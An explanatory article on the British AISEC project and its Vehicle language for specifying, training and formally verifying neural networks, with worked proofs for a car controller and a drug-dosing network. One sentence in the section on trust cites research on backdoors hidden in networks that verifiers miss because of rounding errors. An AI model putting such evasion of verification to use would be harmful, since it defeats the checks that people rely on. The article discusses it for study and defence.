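# AISEC: AI Secure and Explainable by Construction

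## The AISEC project: aims, funding and people

AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction) was a British research project on how to build AI systems that provably follow stated rules. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, paid for it. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh led the work from September 2020, with the universities of Edinburgh and Strathclyde as partners. The project's main product is Vehicle, a language in which a user writes down once what a neural network must do. Vehicle's compiler translates this into the forms that training, checking and proof software need.

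A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so it has no human-written rules that someone could read to find out what it will do with a new input. Developers usually test the network instead, but tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A network that takes 100 numbers, each with only ten possible values, has 10^100 possible inputs, and a million test cases leave practically all of them untried. AISEC's researchers wanted proofs that cover whole regions of inputs at once.

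### The basic terms

Suppose a car has a small network that takes the distance to the nearest obstacle and sets the brakes, from 0 (off) to 1 (full force). The sensor measures distances up to 100 metres. Networks train more easily on small numbers, so the software first divides the distance by 100, which turns 7 metres into 0.07. Converting a meaningful quantity into the numbers a network takes as input is called *embedding*.

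The engineers want hard braking whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. A requirement written precisely enough for a program to check is a *specification*. With x for the converted distance and f(x) for the braking force, theirs is:

for every x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1, f(x) ≥ 0.8.

A *neural network verifier* takes the trained network and the specification, and either proves that the specification holds for every x in the region, finds an x that breaks it (perhaps 0.073, where the force drops to 0.2), or runs out of time without an answer. Because a verifier can run out of time, researchers often try many regions and report the *verified share*, which is 75% if the verifier proves the specification for 150 of 200 regions. AISEC's researchers mostly used a verifier called Marabou.

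*Robustness* is a specification that makes sense for almost any network. If two inputs differ by at most a small amount ε, the outputs must differ by at most δ. For a classifier, the predicted class must stay the same. For example, a network that controls braking should not brake fully at a reading of 7.30 metres and not at all at 7.31, or the reverse.

Ordinary training corrects a network only on its examples, so it doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on inputs between them. A *differentiable logic* turns the true-or-false requirement into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. For the brakes, that number could be max(0, 0.8 − f(x)). A force of 0.5 would then score 0.3, and a force of 0.9 would score 0. Training can lower this score step by step, whereas a result of "false" doesn't indicate which changes to the network would help.

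Proving that the car stops in time also requires reasoning about speed, tyres and the physics of braking. That reasoning belongs in a *proof assistant* (or interactive theorem prover), software such as Agda, Rocq or Isabelle in which people write proofs that the computer checks. The verifier's result is about the number 0.07, while the physics is about 7 metres, and AISEC's researchers call the problem of linking the two reliably the *embedding gap*. If a mechanic fits a sensor that reports feet, the proof about x remains valid, but the car may still hit the wall.

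### The original plan

On the project's website, the AISEC team explained its motivation by saying it expected all working AI systems to need security laws or policies as AI takes over more tasks, and ultimately something like the "three laws of robotics" in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The acronym is a play on Asimov's first name. The team planned to turn policies stated in human terms into properties that a machine can check, an approach it called "policy-to-property".

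AISEC planned to write security and safety contracts into AI programs as types. In everyday programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler uses it to reject a program that tries to multiply a name by a date. AISEC planned to use the far more expressive types that programming-language researchers have developed, which can require, for example, "a braking force of at least 0.8 whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres". Light automated tools would check the contracts, chiefly SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The team also promised a single integrated development environment, an application for writing and checking code, with facilities for lawyers, security experts, verification experts and system engineers. Industrial partners would help to build it and test it on autonomous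 vehicles and chatbots.

Work on the idea began before the AISEC grant. Komendantskaya's *My Research interests* lists a five-month project on "neural networks with security contracts", which started in November 2019 and was funded by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A year-long project on continuous verification of neural networks began in April 2020. David Aspinall of Edinburgh shared both grants with her, and Wen Kokke, later one of AISEC's researchers, worked on the second.

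"By construction" therefore means, fairly exactly, that developers start with the requirement and train and check the network against it, instead of auditing the network after it is built. "Explainable" is harder to pin down, because the project's description doesn't define it. In most AI research the word refers to accounts of individual decisions, such as which pixels led a network to see a pedestrian, but AISEC's plan doesn't propose these. The word probably means that a person can read the requirements the system provably meets, and so knows something about its behaviour without an account of each decision. Matthew Daggitt's abstract in the programme for the project's 2021 workshop (AISEC, 2021) supports this reading. It describes Vehicle as a "single high-level human readable interface" for a network's properties throughout its life. This kind of explanation offers less than the name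 suggests, since a driver who asks why the car braked just now would learn only that it had to brake within 10 metres.

The boldest part of the plan was to serve lawyers and engineers with one environment. Jonathan Protzenko of Microsoft Research, a guest at the same workshop, pointed to the difficulty in the abstract for his talk on Catala, a programming language for writing law as code. He wrote that "programmers and lawyers do not think alike" and that few people are expert in both fields. Later accounts of the project differ in how much of this aim they retain. The University of Southampton repeats the original text almost word for word, including the mention of lawyers, but names the environment Vehicle. Lucas Cordeiro and Mustafa Mustafa give a narrower summary in *Security for all in an AI enabled society*, their slides for a joint meeting of EPSRC's AI security projects. They describe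 Vehicle as having a user-friendly language, using existing verifiers, combining training with verification, and connecting results about networks to the verification of larger systems. Their summary omits types and lawyers, and adds security applications as a third area of use alongside vehicles and language.

One EPSRC reviewer wrote that the project "isn't the final answer in work towards secure AI systems", but still wanted it funded. AISEC displays the comment on its site.

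### Money and dates

The grant came from the EPSRC call "Security for all in an AI enabled society". Cordeiro and Mustafa put the council's commitment at £7,025,040 for four projects at eleven universities. This is 80% of the projects' full economic cost, the share that British research councils normally pay, and the universities cover the rest. Besides AISEC, the call funded CHAI, on how households can protect themselves when their devices use AI; SAIS, on the security of assistants such as Alexa and Siri; and EnnCore, on verifying and interpreting neural networks. EnnCore was the closest to AISEC in subject, and its Manchester team hosted the joint meeting. EnnCore's *Security for all in an AI enabled society* gives the meeting's programme, which includes a talk on verifying language systems by Marco Casadio, AISEC's doctoral student.

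AISEC's own share is less clear. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* page lists two EPSRC awards, £456,154 and £382,190, which total £838,344 but cover only Edinburgh's part. The University of Strathclyde's *Grants* page lists AISEC without an amount. Heriot-Watt led the project and had more of the named researchers than either partner.

The only figure for the whole project comes from the University of Southampton's *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya*, which describes AISEC as a £3 million project but gives no basis for the number. SAIS received £1.5 million, according to King's College London's *EPSRC awards £1.5m funding to King's-led Secure AI Assistants research* (2020), and a Manchester project list in Cordeiro and Mustafa's slides puts EnnCore at £1.72 million. If both figures were calculated on the same basis as the call's total, about £3.8 million remains for AISEC and CHAI. A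 full £3 million for AISEC would leave £0.8 million for CHAI's four universities. If £3 million was AISEC's full economic cost, EPSRC's 80% share would be £2.4 million, leaving £1.4 million for CHAI, which seems more plausible. This is inference from rounded sums, and an award record could overturn it.

The end date also varies between sources. Edinburgh's page gives 31 August 2023, while another copy of the university's record, also titled *AISEC*, lists the same awards but gives 31 December 2024. The University of Strathclyde dates its part from December 2020 to November 2023, and Komendantskaya gives 1 May 2025 as the end of the whole grant. Edinburgh's earlier dates and Strathclyde's both span exactly three years, so the simplest explanation is that EPSRC extended a three-year grant.

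### The people

Ekaterina Komendantskaya, professor of computer science at Heriot-Watt, led the project. She had worked on the connections between logic and neural networks since her 2007 doctoral thesis. She had also spent 13 months as a researcher in the French group Marelle, a centre for the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). In 2019 she founded Heriot-Watt's Lab for AI and Verification, which became AISEC's base.

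The other investigators' expertise closely matches the parts of the plan. AISEC describes Aspinall as a software security specialist whose earlier work included policy languages for mobile devices and user interfaces for proof assistants. Robert Atkey of Strathclyde contributed expertise in type theory, particularly type systems that track how information flows through a program or how much time and memory it uses. Verena Rieser led Heriot-Watt's language-processing group, which had reached the finals of Amazon's contest for conversational systems, so she supplied the chatbots. Burkhard Schafer, professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, covered the law. Oliver Lemon, a Heriot-Watt professor who works on conversational AI and robots, is on the team page but not in Komendantskaya's list of grant holders, so he probably joined after the award.

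Research associates did much of the daily work. Daggitt, who had run the standard library of the proof assistant Agda since 2017, worked on connecting networks to formal proofs, as did Kokke, a programming-languages researcher. Luca Arnaboldi had worked on the security of small connected devices, and Scott McLachlan had degrees in law and business and a doctorate in computer science. Tanvi Dinkar, a former dialogue engineer for the car industry, worked on the ethics of conversational AI. Casadio studied how to impose logical constraints on networks through training, and Natalia Slusarz wrote a doctorate on verifying them. Another doctoral student, Ronny Bogani, had been a trial attorney in the United States for nearly two decades and worked on children's rights and AI.

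### What the partners did

AISEC lists twelve industrial partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft Research, the self-driving company Five AI and the vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA. Companies often lend their names to grant applications, so the list alone is weak evidence that they contributed to the project or used Vehicle.

The evidence is firmer for a few of them. The oil-services company SLB (formerly Schlumberger) sponsored the studentship of Ben Coke, a Heriot-Watt doctoral student, and took him on as an intern. Imandra, which makes automated reasoning software, paid for Remi Desmartin's doctorate on verifying neural networks with its product. That work led to a joint 2025 paper by Desmartin, Imandra's Grant Passmore and others on a certified checker for verifiers' proofs, listed in Heriot-Watt University's *Ekaterina Komendantskaya*. Symphonic, a software company, worked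 with Atkey's group at Strathclyde from 2017 to 2019, before AISEC existed.

The project also had an industrial board. The schedule for its September 2021 meeting in Edinburgh listed four organisations to introduce themselves: HORIBA MIRA, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Syselek and Thales. Only the first two are on the list of twelve. One panel was to discuss which tools would make AI verification accessible, and the other whether "new actors need new laws". These were early conversations about needs and provide little evidence of later use.

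Among the academic partnerships, the collaboration with Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is the best documented. Omri Isac, also of the Hebrew University, did two internships under the project, and both he and Katz co-authored AISEC papers. Slusarz had an internship with the IT University of Copenhagen. The remaining academic partners were Edwin Brady at St Andrews, Marco Gaboardi at Boston University and Henning Basold at Leiden.

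### Outputs

The publications follow the investigators' specialities. Some papers cover Vehicle and the translation of specifications for solvers and proof assistants. Others cover robustness and how to train for it, first in neural networks generally and then in networks that process language. For language networks, the team also built test problems for verifiers. Legal and ethical papers cover road rules for autonomous vehicles, children's rights and the side effects of AI on society. Applications to a gliding drone and to network intrusion detection came late, in 2025 and 2026.

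Some of the publications AISEC lists have little to do with proof. One, *Mirages* (2023), by Abercrombie, Cercas Curry, Dinkar, Rieser and Talat, is about anthropomorphism in dialogue systems, that is, chatbots that seem human.

Project members also worked on public policy. AISEC's *Engagement and Impact* lists a response to the British government's 2022 consultation on self-driving vehicles, a contribution to a 2023 expert report on new technologies in Scottish policing, and advice on road-traffic law for autonomous vehicles in Dubai. All of this work drew on legal expertise, and none of the entries mentions a verified network.

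### Successor projects

Komendantskaya now holds a chair at the University of Southampton as well as the one at Heriot-Watt. Her later project with Atkey, Radu Mardare and Matteo Capucci, "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", began in September 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, pays for it through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme.

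The new project studies the mathematics behind differentiable logic. A quantitative logic gives each statement a degree of truth, whereas classical logic allows only true or false. According to AISEC, Mardare presented a related idea at its seminar in October 2021. The approach replaces the equation s = t with equations that include a number e, which mean that the distance between s and t is at most e. Such a theory could determine which ways of scoring a broken requirement are mathematically sound. The University of Strathclyde lists the project as ending in August 2026, but *Dr Robert Atkey*, a newer staff page, lists it as running into 2027, probably after an extension.

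Vehicle is also used in doctoral training. Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh jointly run D2AIR, a centre for dependable AI in robotics that plans to fund 88 doctoral students between 2024 and 2032. Heriot-Watt University's *Project to make robotics and AI safer secures share of £117m funding* (2023) reports that it is one of twelve centres sharing £117 million. In September 2024 AISEC announced, above a description of this centre, that PhD students were learning with Vehicle, but it did not describe the course or give the number of students. The University of Southampton advertised for a doctoral student to extend the formal study of differentiable logics to a language as rich as Vehicle. SLB remains involved as the industrial partner for another studentship with Komendantskaya, on training models to satisfy logical constraints, which runs from 2026 to 2031.

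## Writing a safety requirement in Vehicle and proving a system safe

AISEC's researchers planned to write safety contracts into programs as types, and first tried this in existing programming languages. *Neural networks, secure by construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) presented two libraries, StarChild for the language F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. Both languages have refinement types, which add a condition to an ordinary type, as in "integer greater than five". With the libraries, a programmer could give a network the type "robust network", and the compiler would pass the condition to an SMT solver.

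For this to work, the programmer had to write the network itself into the program. The example network in the *StarChild* documentation has two inputs, two weights of about 17,562 and a constant of about −25,993. Its output is near 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes a logical "and". Useful networks have thousands or millions of weights, and Kokke and colleagues found that SMT solvers do not scale to networks that large.

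Two years later, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) moved the requirement into a separate language called Vehicle. They saw the same problem of size in proof assistants, where recent work in Coq had handled networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. Developers also keep retraining their networks, so a copy inside a proof soon goes out of date. Verification can take hours or days, but people who write proofs recheck them regularly as they work. Proof assistants are also badly equipped for training, which needs the requirement too. In Vehicle, the network therefore stays in an ONNX file, a standard format for trained networks, and the specification gives only its name and the number of inputs and outputs.

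### A proof in three parts

Suppose that a program s relies on a network f. An embedding function e turns meaningful inputs into the network's numbers, and a function u turns the outputs back into meaningful quantities. The working controller is then u ∘ f ∘ e, which means "embed, run the network, convert back". Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also titled *Vehicle*, divide the proof that the whole system has a safety property Ψ into three statements:

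- Any controller h that meets the requirement Φ makes the system safe: ∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)).
- Any network g with a certain property Ξ of its raw numbers meets the requirement once it is embedded: ∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- The trained network has that property: Ξ(f).

Proof assistants are good at proving the statement about the system, since it involves only ordinary software and physics. Verifiers are good at proving the statement about the trained network, and can handle up to millions of neurons. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred.

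Neither verifiers nor proof assistants are well suited to the statement that links Φ to Ξ, a problem called the embedding gap. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversions, and a proof assistant would require someone to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Users typically wrote the requirement three times, for training, verification and proof, and trusted that the versions agreed. With Vehicle, the user writes Φ, e and u once, and the compiler works out Ξ.

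### Why the car stays on the road

The team's standard example adapts a problem that Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so it must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. A cross-wind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre with an error of at most 0.25. The controller takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

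The requirement is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The expression 2x − y is where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement. If the readings were 1 and then 2, the car is heading for 3, and the controller must output a value between −4.25 and −1.75 to pull it back.

To see why this is enough, take three successive positions p₀, p₁ and p₂. The movement from p₀ to p₁ was the car's velocity plus the wind speed. Both carry over into the next step, where the controller adds c and the wind adds a shift w, so

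p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + w = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w.

The controller doesn't know the true positions. It has the readings x = p₁ + e₁ and y = p₀ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are the sensor errors. Substituting these gives

p₂ = w − 2e₁ + e₀ + (c + 2x − y).

The four terms are at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and just under 1.25 in size, so p₂ is less than 3 from the centre.

Induction extends this to all future time. The car starts at the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, so its first step takes it at most 1 metre away. If two successive positions are within 3 metres of the centre, both sensor readings are within 3.25 metres, so the requirement applies and the next position is also within 3 metres. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda for arbitrarily long sequences of wind shifts and sensor errors.

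The model lets the wind speed and the car's sideways velocity grow without limit, whereas real tyres would eventually lose their grip. The task also doesn't need a neural network, because the formula c = y − 2x makes the bounded sum exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their network of over 20,000 nodes was "complete overkill" for the task. They chose the example to show how the tools connect.

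### From specification to queries

The requirement for the car takes only a few lines of Vehicle. This version is slightly shortened, with simpler names:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeInput x =
  -3.25 <= x ! now <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! before <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
          + 2 * (x ! now) - (x ! before) < 1.25

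@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and `x ! now` is the current reading. The types record the size of each array, so the compiler rejects a specification that refers to a third reading. The function `normalise` is the embedding, which maps distances between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1. The rest of the specification is in metres, so a road engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can check it.

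Marabou, the verifier, searches for inputs that satisfy a list of inequalities. To prove that a property holds for every input, Vehicle therefore uses Marabou to search for an input that violates it. The car's requirement fails if the sum is too low or too high, so Vehicle generates a query for each case.

The queries may mention only the network's own numbers, which are the inputs x₀ and x₁ and the output y₀. Since x₀ = (x + 4)/8, the limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Reversing the conversion gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, which turns the sum into 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4. Daggitt and colleagues print the resulting queries, which both require x₀ and x₁ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and then add one inequality each:

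- sum too low: 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
- sum too high: −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25

If neither query has a solution, the requirement holds. If Marabou finds one, Vehicle converts it back to the original units. For instance, x₀ = 0.75, x₁ = 0.625 and y₀ = −1 would mean the car went from 1 metre to 2 metres off centre and the controller steered back too weakly.

In 2022 Marabou settled both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop, but the network used then took its readings directly in metres. The compiler at that time could not even rearrange x₀ = v + 2 into v = x₀ − 2, so it would have rejected the normalised version above. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the algorithm that removed this restriction. For example, if a specification gives a network the inputs x₀ = a + b and x₁ = a − b, the compiler works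 out that a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2 and substitutes these everywhere.

Such equations take a lot of computation to solve when the input is large. For a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total, the standard method of elimination can take a number of steps proportional to 784³, or about 480 million. The new algorithm keeps whole arrays together where it can, and in the paper's tests its running time grew only linearly with input size.

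### Requirements that Vehicle rejects

Vehicle can use Marabou to prove only the kinds of statement that Marabou supports. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so a specification may double a sensor reading but may not multiply one reading by another. Specifications also may not alternate "for every" and "there exists", as in "for every position of the car there is a wind speed at which the controller does nothing". Marabou can check a plain "for every" statement by searching for one input that violates it. Violating the alternating statement takes a position at which every wind speed makes the controller act, and no single input can establish that.

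Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so rejecting one without explanation would help the user little. When Vehicle finds a problem, it type-checks the specification again under special rules that track where non-linear terms or alternating quantifiers arise. The result is in effect a proof that the specification is unsuitable, which Vehicle turns into an error message pointing the user to the source of the problem. Daggitt and colleagues use the same type-checker, with different rules, to prepare specifications for training and for export.

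### Getting the result into a proof assistant

The Vehicle user manual explains that Vehicle can only be used to reason about networks, so the user exports the specification to a proof assistant once Marabou has verified the network. The exported Agda file declares the controller as a function with no definition and includes the requirement as a fact about that function. The user then uses this fact in the proof about the car.

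Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead stores the verification result with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. On each check, Agda calls Vehicle to compare the stored hash with the current file's. If someone has retrained the network, the proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

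The 2022 paper describes a gap in this protection. Someone could edit the exported Agda file, for example by changing 1.25 to 0.25, and Vehicle would not detect the change, because Agda gave Vehicle no way to find the file.

To export to proof assistants such as Agda, Vehicle must also distinguish Booleans, which a program can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. The condition of an "if" must be a Boolean, while a claim about every output of the network must be a proposition because the assistant has no copy of the network to run. In 2022 users had to label the two kinds themselves, but the compiler now infers them from context.

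*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle's export beyond Agda to Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and proves the car safe in all four. Supporting each proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for Vehicle's links to training and verification. Only the Agda and Rocq versions use the stored hashes, so Isabelle or Imandra would still accept an old theorem after someone replaced the network.

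The August 2026 paper acknowledges a doctoral training centre and an EPSRC studentship but not the AISEC grant, which the 2022 and 2025 papers credit. The 2026 paper is best counted as a continuation of AISEC's work.

### A drug-dosing controller

The choice of proof assistant matters because different assistants have different mathematical libraries. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports fractions to it, whereas Rocq has extensive libraries for derivatives and continuity. The 2026 paper uses the Rocq libraries for a harder example, a network that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network has five inputs: the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 nodes, and one output, the dose.

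The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, which is 30 in the exported file. The model treats the body as a single pool of blood with volume V. A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

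The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak does not exceed the limit. With the exported values (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10), each unit of drug adds about 0.0415 at its peak, so a patient whose concentration is 20 may receive at most about 241 units. The proof assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. The concentration from earlier doses is then only falling when a new dose arrives, so the total can't exceed the sum that the network must keep within the limit. Induction over the doses extends this result to unlimited time. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

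Fully automatic tools for such systems usually cover only a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred steps. Samuel Teuber, a co-author of the 2026 paper, and others had already used another prover, KeYmaera X, to obtain guarantees for unlimited time, but they combined the proofs about the network with those about the physics by hand.

The medical result is much weaker than "a safe dosing device" suggests. The model is simple and holds the patient's temperature, blood count, age and weight fixed throughout the treatment. The requirement rules out only overdoses, so a network that gave every patient 0.0005 units would pass but leave the infection untreated. The researchers trained their network with Vehicle to show that the specification can be met.

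In the printed files, the specification that the researchers verified also differs slightly from the requirement that the Rocq theorem assumes. Marabou does not handle strict inequalities well, so they adapted the specification to require a dose that is always above zero and that falls below 0.001 once the concentration reaches 99% of the limit. This contradicts the theorem's requirement only at a concentration of exactly 30, where any positive dose takes the patient over 30. The excess is under 0.0001 and medically irrelevant.

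### What the user has to trust

A theorem about the car depends on Vehicle and Marabou as well as the proof assistant. The proof assistant accepts Vehicle's result that the network meets the requirement, and Vehicle gets that result from Marabou. An error in either tool could make a false theorem look proved.

There are proofs for part of this chain. Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke defined the meaning of Vehicle's core language mathematically and proved in Agda that the translations for training and for verification are both sound. They also proved that the outputs of the two translations are equivalent in a general logical sense, so training aims at the same property that the verifier checks. These are strong results, but they apply to a mathematical model of the translations. The compiler that people run is a separate program written in Haskell.

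Export has weaker support. Daggitt and colleagues give a pen-and-paper proof that its main stage preserves the meaning of a specification, assuming that the type-checker and related components are correct. The proof doesn't cover the last stage, which writes the text for each proof assistant. The Rocq file for the car in the paper's appendix appears to contain an error from this stage. It defines the normalised reading as x + 4/8 rather than (x + 4)/8, so a reading of 2 metres becomes 2.5 instead of 0.75. The file therefore asserts the safety bound for a network given the wrong inputs, a claim Marabou never checked. The Agda and Imandra versions group the terms correctly.

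A certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a much simpler program can check, so certificates could reduce the need to trust the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), Marabou can already produce them for several common types of network. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors. A slower checker, written in Imandra, uses exact arithmetic. As of August 2026, connecting certificates to Vehicle was planned but not yet done.

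Even a perfect certificate would not rule out rounding errors. Vehicle and Marabou treat a network's numbers as exact reals, but deployed networks store them with limited precision, often 32 bits and sometimes as few as 4. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that violate a "proved" property once a computer rounds the numbers, and by Zombori and others, who hid backdoors that verifiers could not detect for the same reason. The car's proof has no room for such errors, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 is exactly 3. Engineers could require a bound below 1.25, but they would still have to prove that rounding errors stay within the added margin.

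### Comparison with CAISAR

Vehicle's closest counterpart is CAISAR, a platform whose specification language is based on WhyML. Developers from both projects contributed to Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, which makes it more even-handed than either team's own papers. CAISAR works with many more verifiers and can combine several on one problem, which Vehicle can't. Vehicle has a more expressive type system, which catches mismatched array sizes before verification starts. It also supports training and export to proof assistants, and Cordeiro and colleagues credit it alone with addressing the embedding gap. They credit CAISAR, but not Vehicle, with progress on the differences between the verified network and the deployed one.

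Daggitt and colleagues write that existing languages, including CAISAR, allow only one use of one network per specification, which would rule out comparing two networks or requiring that a larger input never give a smaller output. Cordeiro and colleagues, however, state that CAISAR can handle several networks. Both may be right if CAISAR first merges the networks into one file. Daggitt and colleagues criticise this common workaround because the user then verifies a different file from the one they deploy.

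CAISAR looks like the better choice for checking a standard property such as robustness with the best verifier available. Vehicle is better suited to a system like the car, where the result about the network is one step in a larger proof.

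## Training networks that a verifier will accept

The proof about the car needs a network that meets the requirement for every pair of readings. Ordinary training rarely produces one, even when the network's accuracy on test examples is high. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers that got roughly nine in ten test images right. When they trained smaller versions the same way, Marabou could prove for at most 1.5% of images that no small change would cause a misclassification.

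Daggitt and colleagues point out that a conventional program is usually close to correct by the time anyone tries to verify it, so a failed proof often leads to a small repair. A network has no faulty line to repair, so developers add the requirement to the training goal, retrain the network and run the verifier again. AISEC's researchers call this loop the continuous verification cycle.

### From requirement to penalty

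The car's controller must keep c + 2x − y between −1.25 and 1.25, where c is its output and x and y are the current and previous readings. If these are 2 and 1, an output of −2 gives a sum of 1, which is within the limits, so the penalty is 0. An output of −1 gives a sum of 2, which is 0.75 too high, so the penalty is 0.75. With s for the sum, the formula is

penalty = max(0, s − 1.25) + max(0, −1.25 − s).

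Lowering the output from −1 to −1.1 reduces the penalty to 0.65, and lowering it to −1.75 reduces the penalty to 0. Training software can calculate how each weight affects the output, so it can adjust the weights to reduce the penalty.

Differentiable logics differ in how they combine the parts of a requirement. DL2 adds up the penalties of statements joined by "and", while Gödel logic uses only the largest. The choice makes no difference for the car, because the sum can't be too high and too low at once. But if a network broke ten conditions, training with DL2 would push it to improve on all ten, and training with Gödel logic only on the worst. Vehicle offers both, along with the Product, Łukasiewicz and Yager logics.

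Training cannot try every reading that "for every" covers, because there are infinitely many. Vehicle's compiler therefore separates the limits on the readings, which define where to search, from the bound on the sum, which becomes the penalty. Training then uses readings within the limits, preferably ones on which the network does badly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common way to find these, starts from one reading, changes it step by step in the direction that makes the result worse, and moves it back within the limits whenever it leaves them.

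Most networks also have to learn a task from examples, so developers minimise a combined loss:

total loss = α × ordinary loss + β × penalty.

The ordinary loss measures errors on the examples, and the weights α and β balance it against the penalty. Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2, so an ordinary loss of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.75 would give a total loss of 0.45. The balance matters because a network can be perfectly robust by giving the same answer to every input, which would make it useless.

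For robustness, Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing the network's output for a changed image with its output for the original, not with the correct answer. Otherwise, a network that is consistently wrong about an image is penalized for poor robustness when the error is one of accuracy, and α and β no longer control separate things.

A low penalty in training does not prove that a network meets its specification. The network may have a penalty of 0 on a million pairs of readings and still break the requirement on a pair between them. According to Daggitt and colleagues, it is still an open problem how to train a network so that it is certain to meet its specification. The verifier therefore has to check the trained network.

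### Three meanings of robustness

Robustness has several definitions, and Casadio and colleagues wanted to know how the choice affects verification. Take an original image x̂ and every image x that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. The main definitions then require the following for every such x:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class gets the highest score.
- **Standard robustness:** the output moves by at most a fixed amount, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
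- **Lipschitz robustness:** the output moves at most in proportion to the input, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|.

Classification robustness and standard robustness can give different results for ambiguous images. Suppose a network gives a scrawled digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, the class has changed even though the output has hardly moved. A small change that raises the figure to 91% moves the output much further but leaves the class at 7. Casadio and colleagues consider the jump to 91% the real fault, and advise against using classification robustness for data with many borderline cases.

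Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness, because changing an input by at most ε then changes the output by at most εL. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network can keep every change in its output below δ and still turn a tiny change in the input into an output change more than L times as large.

### The image experiment

The experiment used two sets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has 28 × 28-pixel pictures of clothes, and the other set has 48 × 48-pixel pictures of German road signs. The networks that Marabou checked had two layers, of 30 and 10 nodes. The researchers had to shrink the first layer from 100 nodes to make verification practical.

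They trained one network on each dataset with the ordinary loss alone, and three more with an added penalty. Two penalties were based on standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness. Classification robustness can't be used directly as a penalty, because which score is highest changes in jumps, and this doesn't show training how to adjust the network. The third penalty therefore used "strong" classification robustness, which requires the correct class to score at least 0.52.

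Marabou then tested each network on 200 images, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. These are the verified shares:

| Dataset and training | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion, ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Fashion, strong classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Fashion, standard | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Fashion, Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
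| Road signs, strong classification | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Road signs, standard | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Road signs, Lipschitz | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

Lipschitz training did best on both datasets, although no network met the Lipschitz property itself on any image. It also had little effect on accuracy. In the networks with 100 nodes, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6% on clothes and rose from 92.4% to 93.1% on road signs.

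Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify, but their choice of parameters makes this less certain. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the output can change by at most 1 under the Lipschitz limit, but by up to 10 under the standard limit. Lipschitz training may have done better partly because its limit was at least ten times tighter. A run of standard training with δ = 1 would have separated the effect of the tighter limit from the effect of the property itself.

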